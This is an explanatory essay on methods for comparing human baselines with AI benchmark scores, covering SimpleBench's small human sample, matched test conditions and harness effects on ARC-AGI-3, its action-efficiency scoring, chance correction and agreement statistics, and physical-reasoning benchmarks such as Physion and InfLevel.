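SimpleBench is a text benchmark of 213 trick questions and everyday problems about space, time and social situations, each with six options. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people, which Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* calls provisional. According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a summary by a browser company that could not recheck its source, the nine were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and each answered 25 randomly selected questions. If that is right, the baseline rests on 225 answers, or about one per question. This allows an estimate of the average score, but it can't show which questions people find hard or whether they accept the answer key.

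The simplest way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for 83.7% is to assume that all 225 answers are independent. The standard error is then the square root of 0.837 × 0.163 / 225, or about 2.5 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 79% to 89%.

That assumption understates the uncertainty, because someone who is good at trick questions will do well on most of their 25. It is safer to treat the nine people as nine measurements. Suppose their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points. This is a guess, but luck alone would produce about 7 points with 25 questions each, and differences in ability would add to that. The standard error would be 12 divided by the square root of 9, or 4 points. With so few people, a 95% interval would extend 2.3 standard errors in each direction, from about 74% to 93%. In 2024 the SimpleBench site listed the score people could reach as "90%+",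 which also falls inside this range.

Nine people were enough when SimpleBench was new, because OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored only 41.7%, far below either interval. By November 2025 the best model on the SimpleBench leaderboard was Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4%, below the first interval but inside the second. Doroshenko reported in a newsletter on AI leaderboards that Claude Fable 5 reached 81.9% in June 2026. On September 8, Tabbit found Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 83.6%.

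All three September scores lie within both intervals, so people no longer have a demonstrable lead on SimpleBench, though the models don't have one either. Determining which group leads would take a larger study. If individual scores do have a standard deviation of 12 points, the study would need about 140 people to narrow the interval to 2 points in each direction.

### What reports leave out

SimpleBench at least reports that it tested nine people. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images, all included in a widely used testing toolkit as of January 2026. They found no human baseline in 52 of the papers, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. The other 21, about a fifth, reported both. One paper stated a time limit for its participants, and one gave the screen resolution.

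Kang and colleagues point out that the original researchers may have tested people carefully without reporting how, and that some only wanted to show that their items could be solved. But readers need the number of participants to calculate a confidence interval, and the instructions and time limits to check whether people and models faced the same task. Of the 47 papers that reported human accuracy, 40 put it above 70%, and researchers often use such scores to argue that a benchmark is worth having.

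For questions about images, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them look for as long as they like. People should get the same items, options and scoring as the models. Where small details matter, they should be able to zoom in, or the report should label their score as limited by the display. Kang and colleagues also recommend reporting the number of participants per item and how much the participants agreed.

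*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, has similar requirements. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use during the test. If a developer compares different summary statistics, such as the model's average score and the best human score, the report has to justify the difference. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and give another reference point for the model's score.

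## Testing models under comparable conditions

A person and a model can attempt the same benchmark item under different conditions. In ls20, an ARC-AGI-3 game about matching symbols, a person sees a coloured picture, presses a key and remembers why. A model usually gets the screen as text, with a value for each of the 4,096 cells, and whether it keeps the reasoning behind its last move depends on the harness. If the person wins and the model loses, the model may be worse at learning new games, or the harness may have discarded what the model had already worked out.

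### Telling a missing ability from a badly matched test

Under Firestone's distinction between performance and competence, a failure is good evidence of a missing ability only if the test method can't explain it. *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* summarises Firestone's recommendations for fairly comparing people with deep neural networks (DNNs), the kind of program behind most current AI. Researchers should give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, and adapt the task to each. For example, a network may pick up pixel patterns too faint for human eyes, so a researcher could blur the pictures first. A network that labels pictures must choose from a fixed list, so people should get the same list, without a "none of these" option. Adapting the task can mean timing how long an infant stares but calculating a surprise score for a video model.

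Experience before the test matters too. A network will rely on texture if texture was a better guide than shape in its training pictures. Firestone argues that concluding from this that neural networks in general see differently from people would be unfair.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that the choice of images had created a difference between people and a network in an earlier study. Researchers had cropped photographs until people could only just recognise the object. When they cropped slightly more, people's accuracy collapsed, while a network's fell much less on the same crops. But those crops were at the limit of human recognition, and the network had a different limit. When Funke and colleagues searched for the smallest crops that a network could recognise, its accuracy also collapsed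 on slightly smaller ones.

Auxiliary demands can hide abilities in language models as well. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested the same abilities with a more demanding and a less demanding method. To test reasoning by analogy, they either had a model write out the answer or checked whether it gave the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. To test grammar, they either asked the model whether a sentence was grammatical or compared the probabilities it gave to a correct and an incorrect sentence. Models scored lower with the more demanding method, and the difference was largest for small models with less training data. Hu and Frank drew a parallel with young children, who may know something before they can show it in a test that also requires them to follow instructions and speak.

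In one case, matching the instructions reversed the result. Andrew Lampinen's 2024 case study, which Ying and colleagues cite in support of matched conditions, tested sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty." Earlier work had found that people handled such sentences more reliably than language models, but the people had received instructions and training, while the models had received only the test sentences. Given a short prompt with much less content than the people's training, large models did better than the people. They also handled deeper nesting than the earlier researchers had tested on people. Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have been guessing at first on the hardest sentences.

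Someone defending a model can blame any failure on an auxiliary demand, and the same problem arises when critics dismiss successes as shortcuts. Defenders can test their explanation by naming the demand, removing it without giving away anything about the answer, and seeing whether the score rises. Hu and Frank's easier methods only partly meet this standard, because a model that lacks the ability can also guess correctly more often when it has only two answers to choose from.

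The strongest models still have this problem, even though the difference shrank with model size in Hu and Frank's tests. ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest recent evidence. In late 2026, a demand on memory in its games still lowered leading models' scores by tens of points.

### Conditions to match or report

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends that people and algorithms complete exactly the same trials, and that the people be new to the task. Tests of models that act over many steps need more conditions. The table lists the main ones for ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize says its testing policy aims to put people and models through the same procedure.

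| Condition | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | This is a game, and the goal is to win | The same, plus how to format a reply |
| Examples | None | None in the prompt |
| Input format | A coloured picture | Text with a value for each cell |
| Memory | Their own, with no scratch paper | Depends on the harness |
| Time | About 20 minutes per game | No clock, but a limit on moves per level |
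| Tools | None | None by default |
| Attempts | One | One |
| Thinking budget | Whatever fits in the time | An effort setting, from none to maximum |

People and models get similar instructions, tools and numbers of attempts. ARC Prize disables code execution unless it states otherwise, and it does not enable web search because a search could leak the private games. It runs each test only once, so a model's score depends partly on luck, as a single person's would.

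The time limits are less alike. A model's run ends when it has made five times as many moves on a level as the human baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level that took so many moves would earn almost no credit anyway. But players have to finish one level to reach the next, so a model that runs out of moves on level 3 also loses any credit it might have earned on the later levels, which count for more.

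Thinking budgets are even harder to match. In ARC Prize's September test, GPT-6 Astra's run at maximum effort with the more favourable harness cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game. A human participant cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Price is a crude measure of thinking, because most of a participant's fee pays for their time. Still, a model with about 25 times the budget has not been held to human limits, and a report should at least state the cost, as ARC Prize does. ARC Prize's policy also caps a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs in that test cost more than $17,000.

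### How the official harness limited memory

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, was doing so badly at small puzzle games. The model wrote private reasoning before each move, but the official harness discarded it afterward. The model still had a record of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move.

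The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each screen takes at least 4,096 characters, so the history held at most about 42 screens, while a game can take hundreds of moves. Few people would play well if they forgot their plan after every key press and could not remember how the game began.

OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from move to move and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model continues from a summary when the history grows too long. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much. Neither change gives the model any information about the games, so the rise is good evidence that the low score came partly from an auxiliary demand, even though OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding one.

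OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records of human play that the average tester would score 48% on the same scale, which penalises wasted moves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then tested the same model on the same games with a harness called Schema. Schema has the model write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan.

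| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games | Compared with the average tester (48%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official, July 2026 | 13.3% | People lead by 35 points |
| OpenAI's, with reasoning kept and history compacted | 38.3% | People lead by 10 points |
| Schema | 95.4% | The model leads by 47 points |

Schema's score is the least comparable with the human score. The model could write and run programs, which the participants could not. It also got more attempts, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher effort setting to rerun every game on which it scored below 80, and kept the better result.

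The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* made OpenAI's improvement look larger than it was by comparing the 38.3% with an official score of 7.8%, a fivefold rise. The 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, and on the public games the rise was threefold. There is no simple way to convert scores between the two sets. The foundation's paper describes the public games as easier than the private ones, while its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

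### One interface for every model, or each provider's own

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the foundation wanted its official leaderboard to use no special harness. A single minimal interface lets readers compare models from different companies. It also excludes strategies from people who know the benchmark, because a score achieved with their help would reflect their intelligence as well as the model's. The foundation compared the test taker to a member of the public who walks into the testing centre without preparation, strategy advice or tools.

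That comparison also supports the other side, because a person in a testing centre remembers earlier moves and doesn't have to decide after each one what to write down before forgetting the rest. OpenAI adds that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, keep that reasoning available to them. If so, an interface that deletes the reasoning puts models that rely on it at a disadvantage. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older OpenAI interface, without features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

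François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company offers to all its customers and did not develop for ARC-AGI-3. Using different settings for different companies creates what Chollet called "a potential parity issue", which is tolerable if the report states the settings and the cost.

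ARC Prize now tests some models with both its standard harness and a provider adapter. The standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the adapter uses the model company's own features for preserving private reasoning and compacting long histories. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter, so the harness accounts for about 36 points. Its best score with the adapter, 99.9%, came at a different effort setting.

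ARC Prize also published more surprising results at other settings. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort. With the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it was higher with reasoning effort set to "none" (35.2%) than to "low" (17.5%). One possible explanation is that a model with no private reasoning has to reason in its visible replies, which the harness can carry forward, while a model with a little private reasoning does some of its reasoning in text that the harness discards.

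The adapter raised the score by 61 points even at the "none" setting, where there should be little private reasoning to preserve. This suggests that its handling of long histories probably matters a great deal, at least when the model reasons little in private. ARC Prize did not test the adapter's two features separately, so we can't tell from the published scores how much each contributes.

Constantin (2026) questioned Astra's 99.9% score in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Astra did need the harness to reach that score, but the harness can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with similar features. The two models played different sets of games, but a difference of about 60 points is much more likely to come from the models than from the games.

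The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), it did so with the adapter, but scored 70.3% with the standard harness, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with its adapter and 49.8% without. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon are 2.5 points apart with their adapters, which is too close to rank them, and 20.5 points apart with the standard harness. The standard harness remains useful for comparing how well models manage with only their own notes.

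The adapter seems the better choice for a comparison with people, who keep their memory between moves. The match is still imperfect because a model with the adapter can consult an exact record of its recent moves, while participants had no scratch paper and nobody remembers a few dozen screens cell by cell.

ARC Prize says a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That is a reasonable goal for AI, but people in the human study didn't have to meet it. The disagreement is over whether memory is part of the test taker or part of the test, which testers have to decide only for models. Testing a model without the memory it has in everyday use answers a narrower question than whether people learn new games better than AI does.

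### General memory and help with particular games

The foundation's strongest evidence against special harnesses comes from an experiment it ran before the launch. It hired researchers to build general-purpose harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness, but it scored 0% on bp35 with or without the harness.

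*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the text format did not hold models back, since Opus 4.6 could solve a game in that format once it had the right strategy. This is convincing for tr87, but a game that the model never solved can't show whether it read the screen properly. The paper also concludes that a harness built for familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. The example fits this poorly, because tr87 was not one of the three games the harness builders had worked with either, so the harness carried over to one new game but not to another.

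An all-or-nothing pattern like this can come from general help as well as from a strategy that happens to suit one game. For example, a harness that only improved a model's memory could raise its score from 0% to nearly 100% in a game where forgetting was the main obstacle, but the score would stay at 0% in a game where the model never worked out the goal.

It is better to compare the provider adapter and Schema by where the help came from and whether it works on games its builders never saw. The provider adapter does well on both counts. OpenAI was already using retained reasoning and compaction in its products, and Astra's 99.9% comes from semi-private games. Schema does less well, because its builders designed it for ARC-AGI-3 and their result comes from the public games. Its 95.4% suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol could do each part of the work when someone else had organised it, but the human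 participants had to organise the work themselves.

Comparisons with humans are harder to judge when a model builds its own tools. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In the maze game tu93, Astra began with a navigation program, added others for combat and predicting patrol movements, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. Nobody gave Astra this strategy, so devising it was a real achievement. ARC Prize still treats the result as the joint performance of a model and its tools, because the human participants had no way to run code.

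The line between model and harness also moves over time. According to the foundation's paper, prompting a model to reason step by step began as an outside technique, which OpenAI later built into its o1 model. The foundation expected the best general ideas from harness research to be built into models too. A memory feature that now counts as outside help may be part of the model by next year.

### A checklist for reading a reported gap

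Companies often announce a score without these details. OpenAI opened its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra with the 99.9% and did not say there which harness it had used. Before accepting that people lead a model, or that a model leads people, a reader can ask:

1. Did people and the model get the same items? GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and 38.3% come from different games.
2. Did both get the same instructions, examples and practice, and in what form did the model receive the items?
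3. What could the model remember from one step to the next?
4. Did anyone who knew the benchmark build or adjust the harness, and has it worked on items that this person never saw?
5. Did the model have tools, extra attempts or a much larger thinking budget, and is its score a single run or the best of several?
6. Does the same side still lead under another reasonable harness? If not, the claim has to name the harness as well as the model and the date.

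## Turning two sets of results into a gap

Even when people and a model have tried the same items under fair conditions, the size of the gap depends heavily on how the scoring method accounts for lucky guesses, wasted moves and questions people disagree on.

### Allowing for chance

Suppose a task offers two answers, and people are right 96% of the time and a model 56%. The gap is 40 points. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the model has covered only 6 of the 46 points between chance and people, or about 13%. Dividing 56 by 96 gives 58%, which overstates the model's ability relative to people because it includes the points that guessing would earn. If the task offered four answers, chance would be 25%, and the same two scores would put the model 44% of the way from chance to people.

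One way to justify this correction is to assume that test takers know some of the answers and guess the rest. On a two-choice test, a model's score of 56% then corresponds to knowing 12% of the answers and guessing half of the other 88% correctly. The human score of 96% corresponds to knowing 92%, and 12 is again about 13% of 92. The assumption is crude, because test takers can also answer from hunches or false beliefs. A model that is consistently misled by a trick can score below chance, and the formula then gives a negative percentage of answers known.

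Correcting for chance also makes scores under different rules easier to compare. On TimeBlind's paired video clips, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2% on individual answers, where chance is 50%, and 48.2% on complete sets of four, where chance is about 6%. These scores are 52% and 45% of the way from chance to a perfect score, so most of the 28-point difference between the raw scores comes from guessing.

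The correction for chance should use the best score a test taker could get without looking at the video or picture, which can be higher than one divided by the number of options. On VSI-Bench's counting questions, for example, someone who always says "2" will beat a random guesser.

Chance-corrected figures become unstable when people score close to chance. On Physion, where people got 71% and chance was 50%, a model at 65% had covered 71% of the distance from chance to the human score. If the true human baseline were two points lower, that share would rise to 79%. The raw gap is good enough for comparing several models on one benchmark, but the corrected figure is better for comparing benchmarks with different formats. Readers can work out either if the report gives the human score, the model score and the chance level.

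### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3 the main worry is blind search rather than lucky guessing, so the ARC Prize Foundation scores models on the number of moves they need, with a measure called Relative Human Action Efficiency. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the idea to a measure from robot navigation that combines whether a robot arrives with how direct its route was. The calculation has four steps:

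1. For each level the model finishes, divide the human baseline's actions by the model's actions and square the result. A level can score at most 1.15, and an unfinished level scores 0.
2. Multiply each level's score by the level's number, add up the results, and divide by the sum of all the level numbers.
3. If the game score is now higher than the weighted share of levels the model finished, reduce it to that share.
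4. Average the scores of all the games.

Scoring counts only actions that affect the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points. The table gives a worked example for a game with five levels.

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Human ÷ model | Squared | Squared × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
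| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 40 | Not finished | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.5 and the weights add up to 15, so the model scores 36.7%. The limit in step 3 is 10/15, or 66.7%, and makes no difference here.

The model finished 80% of the levels. Weighting the levels lowers its score to 66.7%, because it missed the last level, which has the most weight. Dividing human actions by model actions lowers the score further to 46.7%, and squaring that ratio lowers it to 36.7%. With people set at 100%, the gap is therefore 20, 33, 53 or 63 points, depending on the scoring method. Real games have at least six levels, so missing only the last one lowers the score less. The last level carries 29% of the weight in a six-level game and 18% in lf52, which has ten levels.

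Unfinished levels can lower the score of a model that otherwise plays efficiently. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports on an agent built around the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent finished 143 of the 183 levels in the public games (78%), and its median level took 0.77 times as many actions as the human baseline, but its efficiency score was only 59.4%.

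The foundation squares the ratio because it considers half credit, which the unsquared ratio would give, too generous for a model that needs twice as many actions as people. The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's Shortform* that the penalty is arbitrary and makes the measure close to a yes-or-no test of whether a model matches people. The objection is fair for low scores. A model that finished all six levels of a game in five times the human actions would score 4%, while one that finished only the tutorial, at human speed, would score 4.8%. Most people would say the first model had learned more about the game.

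High scores are hard to interpret too. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its provider adapter and at maximum effort, used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average and scored 98.6%. A model that exactly matched the baseline on every level would score higher, at 100%. Relative Human Action Efficiency is a reasonable measure of how much experience a model needs to learn a game, but it should appear next to the share of levels completed and the plain ratio of actions.

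### The April 2026 changes

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the human baseline on each level was the second-best result among about ten players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that leaving out the top player was meant to remove outliers while still representing competent play. On April 14 the foundation switched to the median player among those who finished the level, using the slower of the middle two when an even number finished. It also raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15.

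ARC Prize said it changed the baseline because of luck. On at least one level, an early, uninformed choice could rule out the shortest solution, so a lucky second-best player could set a baseline that equally good players had no chance of meeting. Squaring increases the penalty from a strict baseline. If the second-best player needed 20 actions and the median player 25, a model that took 50 would score 16% on the old baseline and 25% on the new one.

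The higher maximum lets fast levels make up for a slow one. Suppose a player easily beats the baseline on the first four levels of the example game, then takes 47 actions on the last, where the baseline is 40. The game score would be 91% if level scores were limited to 1, but it is 100% with the limit at 1.15. ARC Prize describes a score of 100% as beating every level with at least median efficiency, but that has not been strictly true since April.

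According to ARC Prize, the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The effect is probably small partly because the median player is still the second-best when only two or three people finish a level. The baseline moves most on levels that nearly everyone finishes, which tend to be the early ones with the least weight. The half point can't apply to every model. *Schema* (2026), a paper about the harness of that name, lists GPT-5.4 at 0.2% and Grok 4.20 at 0.1% on ARC Prize's September leaderboard, so either they gained less or ARC Prize never rescored them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on the same day, so earlier and later scores on the public set come from partly different games.

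*ARC-AGI-3* is inconsistent about the new maximum. Its text limits a level's score to 115%, but its equation limits the ratio of human to model actions to 1.15 and then squares it, which would allow a score of 132%. The equation is probably a mistake, because ARC Prize's official documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, also limits a level's score to 115%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* describes the change as raising the score cap from 100% to 115%. Banwait and *Schema* both apply the limit after squaring.

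The printed equation gives noticeably different results from the documented rule. If the model in the example had finished levels 1 and 3 in half as many actions as humans, it would score 40.7% under the documented rule and 45.3% under the equation. Under the documented rule, a model reaches the maximum by using about 7% fewer actions than people, and reducing actions further does not raise the score.

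The average participant scores well below 100%, the figure used for people on this measure. momom2 guessed from the published charts that the average was between 40% and 80%, and OpenAI estimated it at 48%. ARC-AGI-2 had the same problem. Its leaderboard lists people at 100%, but a LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, argues that the figure should be about 53%, and other accounts give an average of 66%. Gemini Deep Think's score of 85% was 15 points behind people if the human figure is 100%, but 19 points ahead if it is 66% and 32 points ahead if it is 53%.

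### When there is no single right answer

Ying and colleagues advise researchers to keep the full spread of people's answers. To compare that spread with a model's, researchers should collect about as many answers from the model as from people, then calculate how far apart the two distributions are.

For ratings on a scale, one suitable measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the model's ratings would have to move to match people's. Suppose half of the participants rate a remark 20 out of 100 and the other half rate it 80. A model that always answers 50, which nobody chose, has the right average but a distance of 30 points. A model that answers 30 half the time and 90 the other half has an average that is 10 points too high, but its distance is only 10.

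For unordered answers, researchers can use the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible answer, they multiply the share of people who gave it by the logarithm of that share divided by the model's share, then add up the results. A perfect match gives zero. If 60% of people find a remark ironic, a model that outputs "ironic" half the time has a divergence of 0.02, and one that outputs it 90% of the time has a divergence of 0.31. If the model always outputs "ironic", the divergence is infinite, because the model never gives the answer that 40% of people chose. This makes the measure sensitive to rare answers, which is a problem when there are only a few samples.

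A model that answered each question at random in the right proportions would match the spread of human answers, but it could contradict itself in ways no individual would. Ying and colleagues therefore want to know whether a model imitating one person stays consistent across related questions. They also warn that people may disagree because a question is badly worded, in which case matching their answers shows little about the ability being tested.

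Many applications need a single answer rather than a distribution of answers, and in those cases disagreement among people limits the score a model can reach. If people split 60 to 40 on an item, no single answer can agree with more than 60% of them, and two people picked at random agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Suppose half of a test's items split people this way and people are unanimous on the rest. The highest possible agreement is then 80%, and the average agreement between two people is 76%. A model that agrees with people 76% of the time is as close to them as they are to each other, even though its score is 24 points below 100%. A model can exceed 76% by always giving the majority answer, which requires no more insight into any one person.

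For ratings, researchers can estimate the limit by randomly splitting the participants into two groups and correlating the groups' average ratings across items. A low correlation means the averages are too noisy for any model to match closely. Each group is half the size of the full sample, so the correlation understates the full sample's reliability. A standard correction turns a correlation of 0.80 between the halves into a reliability of 0.89 for the full sample. Even a model that predicted the true averages exactly would then be expected to correlate at only about 0.94 (the square root of 0.89) with the measured ones.

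### Whether people and models miss the same items

A model can match people's accuracy but make different mistakes, as did the models in Physion that matched people's overall score. Suppose people, by majority vote, and a model each get 80 of 100 items right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on about 64 items and both wrong on about 4, so their results would agree on about 68%. The statistic Cohen's kappa measures how far the actual agreement exceeds this expected level, as a share of the largest possible excess.

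| Items both miss | Items only one side misses | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 92% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 32 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 40 | 60% | −0.25 |

The accuracy gap is zero in every row, but only the model in the top row makes mostly the same mistakes as people. Kappa is more useful than the gap when a model is supposed to predict where people will go wrong. If the model only has to be right, the one in the bottom row may be the best, because people and the model could catch each other's errors.

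A high kappa does not prove that a model thinks as people do. Blurred pictures and wrong answer keys also produce shared errors, so researchers should compare the result with the kappa between two groups of people. The method also needs plenty of errors. If the model and the people both score 98% on 100 items, each has missed only two, and researchers can learn very little from whether they missed the same two.

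### How sure to be about a gap

The uncertainty in a gap comes from both scores. Suppose the model with 56% answered 200 two-choice items. Its standard error is the square root of 0.56 × 0.44 / 200, or 3.5 points. If the 96% comes from 20 people whose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the human standard error is 0.9 points. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 3.6 points, which gives a 95% range of about 33 to 47 points. People clearly lead, but the model's range runs from 49% to 63%, so it may have covered between none and 28% of the distance from chance (50%) to the human score.

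That calculation treats the two scores as unrelated, which wastes information when both sides answered the same items. A better method takes the difference on each item and calculates the standard error of the average difference. This gives 2.8 points in the top row of the kappa table and 5.7 in the middle row, where the mistakes are unrelated. Shared errors make the estimate of the gap more precise because a hard item lowers both scores without changing the difference between them.

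Levels of the same ARC-AGI-3 game are not independent, since a player who gets stuck never sees the later ones, so the standard error should be calculated across whole games. If a model's scores on the 55 semi-private games had a standard deviation of 40 points (a guess, but plausible if many games end near 0% or 100%), the standard error would be 5.4 points. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the standard harness would then suggest a score of about 52% to 73% on new games of the same kind. Running the model again would help show how much luck affected its score on these games, but not how it would do on others.

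The human baseline also contains error, and squaring magnifies it. If the baseline on a level is 10% too high, the model's score on that level will be 21% too high unless it reaches the maximum. For the public games, researchers can account for this with the 342 human replays ARC Prize has released. They draw 25 games at random, allowing repeats, and redraw the players within each game in the same way. They then recalculate the baselines, the average participant's score, the model's score and the gap, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps is a range that reflects both the choice of games and the small number of people who played each one.

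## Physical reasoning from pictures and video

People can usually tell that a stack of boxes is about to fall, and they know that a ball that rolled behind the sofa is still there. Psychologists call this ability intuitive physics. It appears early. Infants correctly reason about many everyday physical events by the age of four and a half months, according to Weihs and Kembhavi, in *Is AI smarter than an infant?*

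The AI models of 2025 trailed people by 39 points on a test of possible and impossible events and by 44 points on a test of basic vision, but by less than 3 points on a test of estimating speeds and sizes. By July 2026, models that could write and run code had narrowed the gap in basic vision to under 4 points.

### Two accounts of how people do it

One account is that people judge whether a stack of boxes will fall by approximate mental simulation. They form a rough model of the stack and run the model forward, somewhat as a video game's physics engine would. They have only a rough idea of where each box is and how much it weighs, so each run comes out a little differently. If the stack falls in most runs, they expect it to fall.

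The other account is that people learn rules of thumb from experience, such as "a block falls if more than half of it sticks out over the edge". A person can apply such a rule using only what they see, without imagining any motion. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* notes that such empirical rules can work perfectly well as an intuitive understanding of physics.

Simulation and the "more than half" rule often predict the same mistakes. Suppose a block sits on a shelf with its centre 1 cm inside the edge, and a viewer's sense of its position is typically off by 2 cm (one standard deviation). The block is stable, but in about 31% of the viewer's imagined runs its centre is beyond the edge and it falls. With the centre 4 cm inside the edge, it falls in only about 2%. Simulation therefore predicts fewer mistakes the further a scene is from the tipping point. But someone who applied the rule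 and misjudged the block's position by as much would make the same mistakes just as often.

A researcher can separate the accounts by using an object for which the rule is wrong. A hammer, for example, can rest with its heavy head on the shelf and more than half of its length sticking out. Someone who relied on the rule would expect it to fall, however clearly they saw it, while a simulation that included the weight of the head would usually predict that it stays put. Hidden objects can also separate the accounts. If people simulate, their estimate of a hidden ball's position should get worse the longer it stays out of sight, because small errors add up. A rule such as "what rolls behind a screen comes out the other side" predicts no gradual decline, but it gives the wrong answer if a wall behind the screen blocks the ball.

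Some of the evidence for simulation comes from Virtual Tools, a 2020 puzzle game. The player picks one of three objects and places it so that a red ball ends up in a green area once the physics starts. The game's designers wrote a program that simulates random placements in a noisy physics engine, plays the most promising one, and adjusts its guesses if that fails. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* reports that the program performed about as well as people. Bear and colleagues cite similar results for falling towers and flowing liquids. In Virtual Tools, though, the program was given the exact position of every object, so its success can't explain how people get from what they see to a model they can run. People may also use rules for familiar cases and simulation for the rest.

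### Predicting contact

Physion, the 2021 test in which people and models predict whether a red object will touch a yellow one, covers eight kinds of scene, including falling dominoes, rolling objects, containers and draped cloth. In one kind of item, a moving block strikes a row of dominoes, and the test taker judges whether the chain of collisions will make the two objects touch. Each of the 800 participants got ten practice items with feedback, then judged 150 scenes of a single kind. Participants did better on rolling objects than on cloth or on objects attached to each other.

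A single wrong answer reveals little, since people got 29% of the items wrong. The scenes that people consistently get wrong, many of which show an object close to falling, are more informative. A noisy simulation of the physics should produce errors on these scenes, but so should a rule applied to an imprecise view of the scene.

Some models received exact object data from the simulator, in an early attempt to separate seeing from reasoning. The best of them matched people's overall accuracy. These models were neural networks that had learned to simulate from examples and had no built-in physics engine. They also did well above chance on kinds of scene that their training had left out. Bear and colleagues concluded that the vision models' main obstacle was extracting a physical description of the scene from the video.

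That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is biased towards it. The networks received information that nobody could see, such as the shapes of hidden surfaces, so their task was easier than that of a person with perfect eyesight. The vision models were also poor at prediction. Their accuracy rose by roughly 9 points when they were given the whole video, including any contact, so they could detect some contacts that they couldn't predict. Most of them had a component for predicting what would happen next, but adding its predictions to the video they had already processed did not improve their answers. A poor description of the scene could have ruined those predictions, so the result does not show whether the underlying problem was in describing the scene or in predicting what would happen next.

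All of these were small research models from 2021 or earlier, and their scores say nothing about the large models of 2026.

### Possible and impossible events

InfLevel, from the Allen Institute for AI, is based on experiments with infants. In one item, a person shows the camera a cup with its bottom cut out, then drops a pen into it. The pen falls through in the possible version and stays in the cup in the impossible one. Two more clips show an ordinary cup, where staying in is possible and falling through is impossible. Weihs and Kembhavi measured how surprising each clip was to a model by how much it differed from videos the model had seen before, then checked whether the impossible clips scored higher.

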